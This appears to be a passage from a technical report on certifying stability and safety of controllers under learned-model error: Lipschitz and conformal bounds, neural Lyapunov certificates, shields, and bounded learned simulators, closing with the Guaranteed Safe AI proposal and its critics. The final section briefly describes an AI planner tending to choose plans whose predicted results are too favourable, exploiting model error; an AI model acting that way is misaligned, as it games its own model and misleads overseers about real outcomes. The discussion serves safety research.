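For example, let the model be ẋ = −x and let measurements give an error bound δ = 0.3 for |x| ≤ 1. Every interval |x| ≤ r with r between 0.3 and 1 is then robustly invariant. The error at x = 1.2 may be very large, but no trajectory that starts in |x| ≤ 1 reaches that point. A bound on only part of the set would not be enough, because trajectories could leave through an unmeasured part of the boundary. Sangeerth and colleagues likewise first collect data from the whole safe set, then prove their result for a smaller set inside it.

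The bound must cover the inputs as well as the states. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data* (2021) requires both the Lipschitz constant and the covering radius to hold on the whole set of states and inputs considered. Measurements taken under one controller give the error only for the inputs that controller applied. A new controller may apply a different input at the same state, where the error may be larger. Sampling one input along with two states raises the number of points from 2,500 to 125,000. Sangeerth and colleagues avoid the extra sampling by assuming that they know exactly how the input acts. The unknown part then depends only on the state, and its bound holds for every controller.

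If the environment changes, d becomes a different function and the old measurements no longer bound it. For example, a robot that picks up a heavier load needs a new δ, regardless of how the old one was estimated.

If the data distribution changes, Lipschitz and Gaussian-process bounds still hold at each state in the region, however often the system visits it, but a conformal bound holds only for episodes like those in the calibration set. If engineers use the conformal bound to design a better controller, that controller produces different episodes and the guarantee no longer holds. Wu and colleagues therefore freeze the controller before calibration, and they no longer claim the guarantee if the starting conditions, disturbances, actuator limits or task change afterwards.

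### Assumptions that data cannot confirm

Measurements can show that an assumed Lipschitz constant L is too small, but not that it is large enough. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates L from the steepest slope between sampled pairs of states, which gives only a lower bound. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) gives a sample size for such estimates. With 691 samples, there is a 99.9% probability that the estimate is consistent with at least 99% of new samples from the same distribution. The remaining 1% may contain the steepest part of the function, so a proof that relies on this estimate has at best a probabilistic guarantee.

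*Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) suggests extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observed slopes to the largest possible one. It also points out that finding the certificate requires the L of the certificate's conditions, which in turn depends on the certificate. The remedy is to guess an upper bound on L, search for a certificate that satisfies it, and raise the guess if there is none.

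Schoellig and colleagues note that, for common activation functions, the product of the norms of a neural-network model's weight matrices bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. The model error is the difference between the system and the network, so its Lipschitz constant L can be as large as the sum of their constants. The system's constant has to come from physics or be assumed.

The kernel of a Gaussian process encodes a similar assumption. Schoellig and colleagues fit a terrain profile from measurements with a gap in the middle. With suitable assumptions, the uncertainty band covered the true profile across the gap. With the wrong kernel settings or the wrong basis functions, the estimate was biased and the band too narrow. The fit at the measured points does not reveal these errors, because the kernel determines the estimate between those points.

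Schoellig and colleagues report that confidence regions for learned models are often difficult to obtain or too conservative, so engineers use sampling to choose safety margins. In their example, a simulated car crosses learned terrain under a speed limit, and the controller keeps the predicted speed below the limit by a chosen number of standard deviations. With no margin, the car exceeded the limit. A margin of two standard deviations reduced the observed violations but raised the control cost, and new data from the gap then lowered that cost without violations. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of outcomes for a single prediction if the Gaussian model is right. A bound that holds for all states at once needs a factor of more than five in the numerical example above, and it also requires a value for B.

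## Learned Lyapunov functions and learned models

A bound on the model error is useful only together with a Lyapunov function whose decrease margin exceeds it. The searches in the second section cover quadratic, polynomial and polyhedral functions. A neural network can represent many more shapes, and it is easy to train one that satisfies the Lyapunov conditions at the finitely many states checked in training. Proving that the conditions hold at every state is harder.

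### Training a network and checking it

Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the network violates the conditions at sampled states. For each sample x, the loss contains the terms

max(0, −V(x)) and max(0, ∇V·f̂ + |∇V|δ).

The first term penalizes negative values of V. The second penalizes violations of the inequality from the second section, and is zero exactly where the decrease margin is at least δ. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights, and often a neural controller's weights too, until both terms are zero at the samples.

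To allow for the states between samples, engineers replace the second term with max(0, ∇V·f̂ + |∇V|δ + ε) for some ε > 0. This works only if the slope of V is bounded. Without a bound, the network can satisfy the stricter condition by scaling V up tenfold, which leaves the margin unchanged. If the slope never exceeds γ, the stricter condition guarantees a margin of at least δ + ε/γ.

Another remedy is to search for counterexamples. A solver looks for a state that violates the conditions, and training resumes with that state added to the training set. This repeats until the solver proves that no violation exists. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) credits Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) with popularizing this approach.

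A bound on slopes can replace the solver. Take the cubic system ẋ = −x + x³ + d with δ = 0.2 and V = x². V falls at every state between 0.3 and 0.8 if

Φ(x) = 2x² − 2x⁴ − 0.4x

is positive there. The slope of Φ on this interval is at most 1.3 in size. At the midpoint, 0.55, Φ is 0.202, and no state in the interval is more than 0.25 away, so Φ is at least 0.202 − 1.3 · 0.25 = −0.123. This is inconclusive, so we halve the interval. The right half now passes, with Φ ≥ 0.063. The left half needs one more split, after which both pieces pass. Five evaluations thus prove the claim for every state in the interval. Closer to 0.209, where the margin equals δ, Φ approaches zero and the pieces would have to become smaller and smaller. Verifiers therefore leave out a ball around the target.

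### Robust certificates from Lipschitz networks

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, combine these steps for errors bounded by a known function of the state. They initialize V and the controller from the standard solution for the linearized model, then train both with the loss above. Two more loss terms raise V on the edge of the region and make it nearly constant there, so that a sublevel set fills as much of the region as possible. Whenever no sampled point violates the conditions, the algorithm keeps this set if it is the largest so far.

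Their networks have layers that cannot stretch distances, which fixes the slope limit γ in advance and gives explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of V. With a second-derivative bound, the uncertainty about Φ on a small box shrinks with the square of the box's width. In the worst case, the number of boxes then grows as the tolerance to the power −n/2 for n state variables, compared with −n if only slopes are known. For four variables and a tolerance of 0.001, that means 10⁶ boxes instead of 10¹², ignoring constant factors.

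The paper tests six simulated systems. The times below are for checking the decrease condition on one graphics card, for the smallest network.

| System | State variables | Certified error | Radius of the ball left out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque up to 0.4 N·m | 0.3 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | turning rate, 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 in one equation | 0.5 | 1.3 s |
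| Cart with a pole | 4 | friction, about 0.01 m/s² | 0.05 | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | side wind, 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | vertical force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h |

For the pendulum, the certified set covers 72% of the region considered, compared with 23% for the standard linear design. dReal, a widely used solver, took about 16 minutes on the same pendulum network when it finished, but ran for more than an hour in two of four trials.

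The certified errors are small in the larger systems. The arm's 0.025 N is the weight of 2.5 grams. A quadrotor whose thrust points 0.02 degrees away from the model's prediction has a sideways acceleration error above 0.003 m/s². Wei and colleagues chose the certified errors before training, so they are not tolerance thresholds, and larger errors might also have passed. But a larger error leaves less slack in Φ, which makes verification slower. Verification time rises by a factor of 68 between the last two systems, and another increase by that factor would bring it to 27 days.

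The verifier also accepts a condition once it has located the minimum of Φ to within 10⁻⁶, even if the true minimum could be slightly negative. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required decrease is only 10⁻⁶|x|, which is smaller than this tolerance wherever |x| < 1, so a run that ended this way would not prove that V decreases there. The algorithm sets the level of the certified set using values of V at sampled points on the region's edge. A complete proof must also show that V does not dip below that level between those points, where the state could otherwise leave the region.

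Wei and colleagues stress that their method does not certify an unknown system. The guarantee, they write, is "exactly as strong as the model-error bound itself", so a bound that holds with 99% probability gives a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. They leave estimating the bound to others.

A controller can also enlarge the error. If the error has slope at most K_x in the state and K_u in the input, and is zero at the target, then |d| ≤ (K_x + K_u γ_π)|x|, where γ_π bounds how strongly the controller reacts to the state. For the cart with a pole, γ_π is 84. A cart 2% heavier than the model assumes accelerates by about 0.01 m/s² less for each newton, so K_u is about 0.01 and the error can reach 0.84|x|. At the edge of the excluded ball, this is 0.042 m/s², about four times the friction that the certificate covers. The controller would need a new certificate for this larger error.

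### Lyapunov shielding

A learned V can also be used to filter control inputs while the system runs. Cirrincione and Fagiolini train a reinforcement-learning policy that adds torque corrections to a classical adaptive controller for robot arms. A shield then corrects each torque so that V̇ ≤ −αV under a learned model. This shield is the safety filter from the section on barrier functions, with V in place of h. They write V as xᵀP(x)x, where the network's output determines the matrix P(x) in a way that always keeps V positive away from the target, so only the decrease has to be checked.

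They give separate theorems on training, model mismatch and sample coverage, and state that a certificate ready for deployment requires all three.

Under the training theorem, the updates of policy, certificate and penalty converge to a point where a small change in any of them brings no improvement. The resulting V may still be invalid, because the average violation at that point can be as large as a preset limit, which lets V rise at some states. The theorem covers an idealized algorithm without the stored past data and other devices that the real one uses.

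For model mismatch, the shield subtracts a margin and requires V̇ ≤ −αV − Lδ under the model, where L is the largest slope of V on the region and δ bounds the model error. If δ is correct, V then falls at the required rate on the real system as long as the state stays in the region and the shield has an admissible torque. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate that L is at most about 600. A model error of 0.01 would then require an extra decrease of 6. In simulations of a two-joint arm with a payload of 0.4 kg and normal friction, they compared the tracking errors:

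| Controller | Tracking error (rad) |
|---|---|
| Classical adaptive controller | 0.417 |
| Learned policy and shield, no margin | 0.247 |
| Learned policy and shield, margin 0.5 | 0.443 |

With L = 600, the margin of 0.5 covers a model error of only about 0.0008, yet it makes tracking worse than with no learning. The best-performing version has no proven robustness to model error. Using the slope of V at the current state instead of its maximum, as in the decrease-margin inequality, would reduce the loss in tracking performance. The value of δ is also a weak point, because the theorem requires the largest error on the region, but the algorithm sets its margin from the average squared error measured in training.

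The shield can also fail numerically. It divides by the squared effect of the torque on V, which approaches zero at some states, so rounding errors there produce large torques. With no payload and normal friction, the tracking error was 22 radians, compared with 0.5 for the classical controller. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute this to the division combined with a policy that had specialized in payloads near 0.4 kg.

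The coverage theorem is the random-sample bound from the previous section. Its uncertainty shrinks as N^(−1/(n+2)), where N is the number of samples and n is the number of state variables. Halving the uncertainty takes 4,096 times as many samples for the two-joint arm, where n is 10, and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ times as many for a seven-joint arm, where n is 35. Cirrincione and Fagiolini themselves call the rate vacuous for n above 10.

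The theorem also incorrectly bounds the largest violation by the average violation at the samples plus the shrinking term. If the violation at x equals x on the interval from 0 to 1, its average is 0.5 and its maximum is 1, and taking more samples does not remove this difference. The bound has to use the largest sampled violation instead of the average, which makes it the covering argument from the previous section.

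A learned certificate also adapts to the policy it was trained with. On the seven-joint arm, a shield trained from scratch intervened in 36% of steps. When training resumed from an earlier checkpoint, the shield intervened in about 70%, whichever reward the researchers tried. They recommend retraining the certificate from scratch whenever the task changes.

### A certificate without a model

*Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments* (Shen, 2025) uses no dynamics model, so it needs no bound on model error. Its input is a recording of the path a robot should have followed and the path it took. A network maps the tracking error to a matrix Q, which defines V = ξᵀQξ, where ξ contains the error and its rate of change. The loss penalizes V wherever it fails to decrease along the recording. The method also works when the controller's code is secret.

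The certificate therefore covers only the recorded path. For example, in the system ẋ₁ = −x₁, ẋ₂ = x₂, a recorded trajectory that starts at x₂ = 0 converges to the target, and V = x₁² + x₂² decreases the whole way. But every trajectory that starts with x₂ ≠ 0, however small, diverges. Without an assumption that links nearby states, such as a Lipschitz constant, no amount of data from one path can rule out this divergence.

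Shen's stated criterion for input-to-state stability is also too weak. It requires only that V̇ ≤ ε for some positive ε, so V could grow at rate ε forever. Input-to-state stability needs V to fall when the state is far from the target. The paper reports no experiments of its own, while the robot-arm study in the previous section, which Shen co-wrote, at least bounded the failure rate on new trajectories.

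### Models that cannot diverge

One can also learn the model and build a Lyapunov function into it. This is attractive for chaotic systems, where a learned model soon departs from the true trajectory but should still reproduce long-run averages. Without a built-in Lyapunov function, many such models eventually produce values that grow without limit, which makes the averages meaningless.

Tang and colleagues prevent this with a projection layer. One network predicts a velocity f̂(x). The model also learns a quadratic V and a level c, and the layer replaces f̂(x) with the closest velocity that satisfies

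V̇ ≤ c − V.

V then decreases wherever it exceeds c, so every trajectory converges to the set V ≤ c, whatever the network's weights. The formula divides by |∇V|², just as the shield divides by the effect of the torque. The division causes no trouble here, because the layer can change the whole velocity and ∇V is zero only at the centre of the set, where the condition already holds.

The loss adds the volume of the set V ≤ c to the prediction error, so that training favours a small set. Tang and colleagues ran the trained models for 50,000 steps of 0.01 time units. On the Lorenz system, the model stayed bounded and its path resembled the true attractor. The same network without the layer diverged on a five-variable system also due to Lorenz and on an eight-variable approximation of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which can describe flame fronts. With the layer, it stayed bounded on both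 systems and approximately reproduced how the energy is spread over frequencies.

The condition limits how fast V may rise inside the set as well as outside it. For the Lorenz equations and the V from the earlier section, it holds everywhere only if the set's radius is at least 48.7, although the absorbing ball's radius is 39.2. If training produces a smaller ball with this centre, the layer changes velocities that were correct. The learned set then contains the model's attractor but may not contain the real system's attractor.

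The guarantee also concerns a differential equation, while a computer advances it in finite steps. Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, work with steps directly. Their model predicts a whole field, such as a fluid's velocity at every point of a grid, one step ahead. The condition is

V(next) ≤ a · max(V(now), c), with 0 < a < 1,

so V shrinks by the factor a at each step until it is at most c. If a prediction violates the condition, a layer pulls it back onto the ellipsoid where equality holds. To keep training smooth, the layer blends the original and corrected predictions, which lets V exceed the limit slightly. The boundedness theorem absorbs the excess by requiring a smaller a. With a blending steepness of 100, for example, a must be below 0.991. Goertzen and colleagues report stable long forecasts with accurate statistics for the full Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and for the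 Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

In both designs, boundedness is a property of the model and need not hold for the true system. A model trained on data from ẋ = x would still be bounded, even though that system's trajectories diverge unless they start at 0. The same holds for the Lorenz system with an extra term εx², where data from the butterfly look normal but some distant trajectories reach infinity.

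An error bound makes the result informative about the real system. Let V = |x − x₀|² and suppose that the real velocity differs from the model's by at most δ. Then V̇ ≤ c − V + 2δ√V, and the distance from the centre falls wherever it exceeds

δ + √(δ² + c).

For c = 48.7² and δ = 10, this is 59.7. The bound has to hold at that distance, where training data may be sparse because a system on its attractor may never go there. Neither paper estimates such a bound, since the aim of both is a usable simulator.

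### Proofs against a world model

The step from a model to reality is also central to a proposal for making advanced AI systems safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Wei and colleagues' work is a small instance in which the AI system is a neural controller, the world model is f̂, and the specification is that the state must not leave a given region.

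Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its own uncertainty, and they do not assume that it is exact. They rank world models on a scale that rises from no explicit model, through learned black boxes and models audited by experts, to models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws. A sound abstraction allows every behaviour that the real system can show. If δ correctly bounds the model error, f̂ together with all errors up to δ is a sound abstraction.

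The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work in this direction through its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) keep many hypotheses about the world instead of one model. They bound the probability of harm under the true hypothesis by searching for a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, and suggest rejecting actions for which the bound is too high. The bound requires the true hypothesis to be among the candidates, just as set-membership identification requires the right form of equations.

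Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. He argues that nobody has an adequate model, or could measure the initial conditions precisely enough, for the threats that matter most, such as the effect of a new molecule on the human body. He expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods at best. A proof about a device also assumes that the device still matches its description, which someone has to check by inspecting it.

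The theorems in this report answer part of this objection. An invariance proof needs neither exact initial conditions nor a forecast, as the Lorenz system's absorbing ball showed. Dickson's point about missing models is harder to answer, because every certificate needs a list of state variables and an error bound that holds throughout a region. Data alone cannot confirm such a bound, as the previous section showed.

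| Error in the world model | What a certificate needs to cover it |
|---|---|
| Wrong parameters or omitted forces | a bound below the decrease margin throughout the region |
| An opponent who picks the worst disturbance | the same bound |
| An omitted variable that reacts to the system | a known gain, with a loop gain below 1 |
| An error that grows faster than the margin | a proof that the state stays in a smaller region |
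| An omitted abrupt event, such as hitting a wall | the event has to be added to the model |
| A harmful outcome missing from the specification | no bound on model error helps |

The second row matters particularly for AI systems. A system that chooses plans by their predicted results tends to pick those for which the model's predictions are too favourable. Neither good average accuracy nor a conformal bound protects against this, because the plans change which states occur. A bound that holds for every state and input does protect against it, since the theorems already allow for the worst error at each moment.

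Such a bound also takes the most work to obtain and use. The largest system in Wei and colleagues' tests has eight state variables, while a model of a hospital or a power grid would have many thousands. The small-gain theorem would let separate teams divide the work, but each team would need a correct gain for its part, and nobody knows how to derive one from physics for the parts that contain people.
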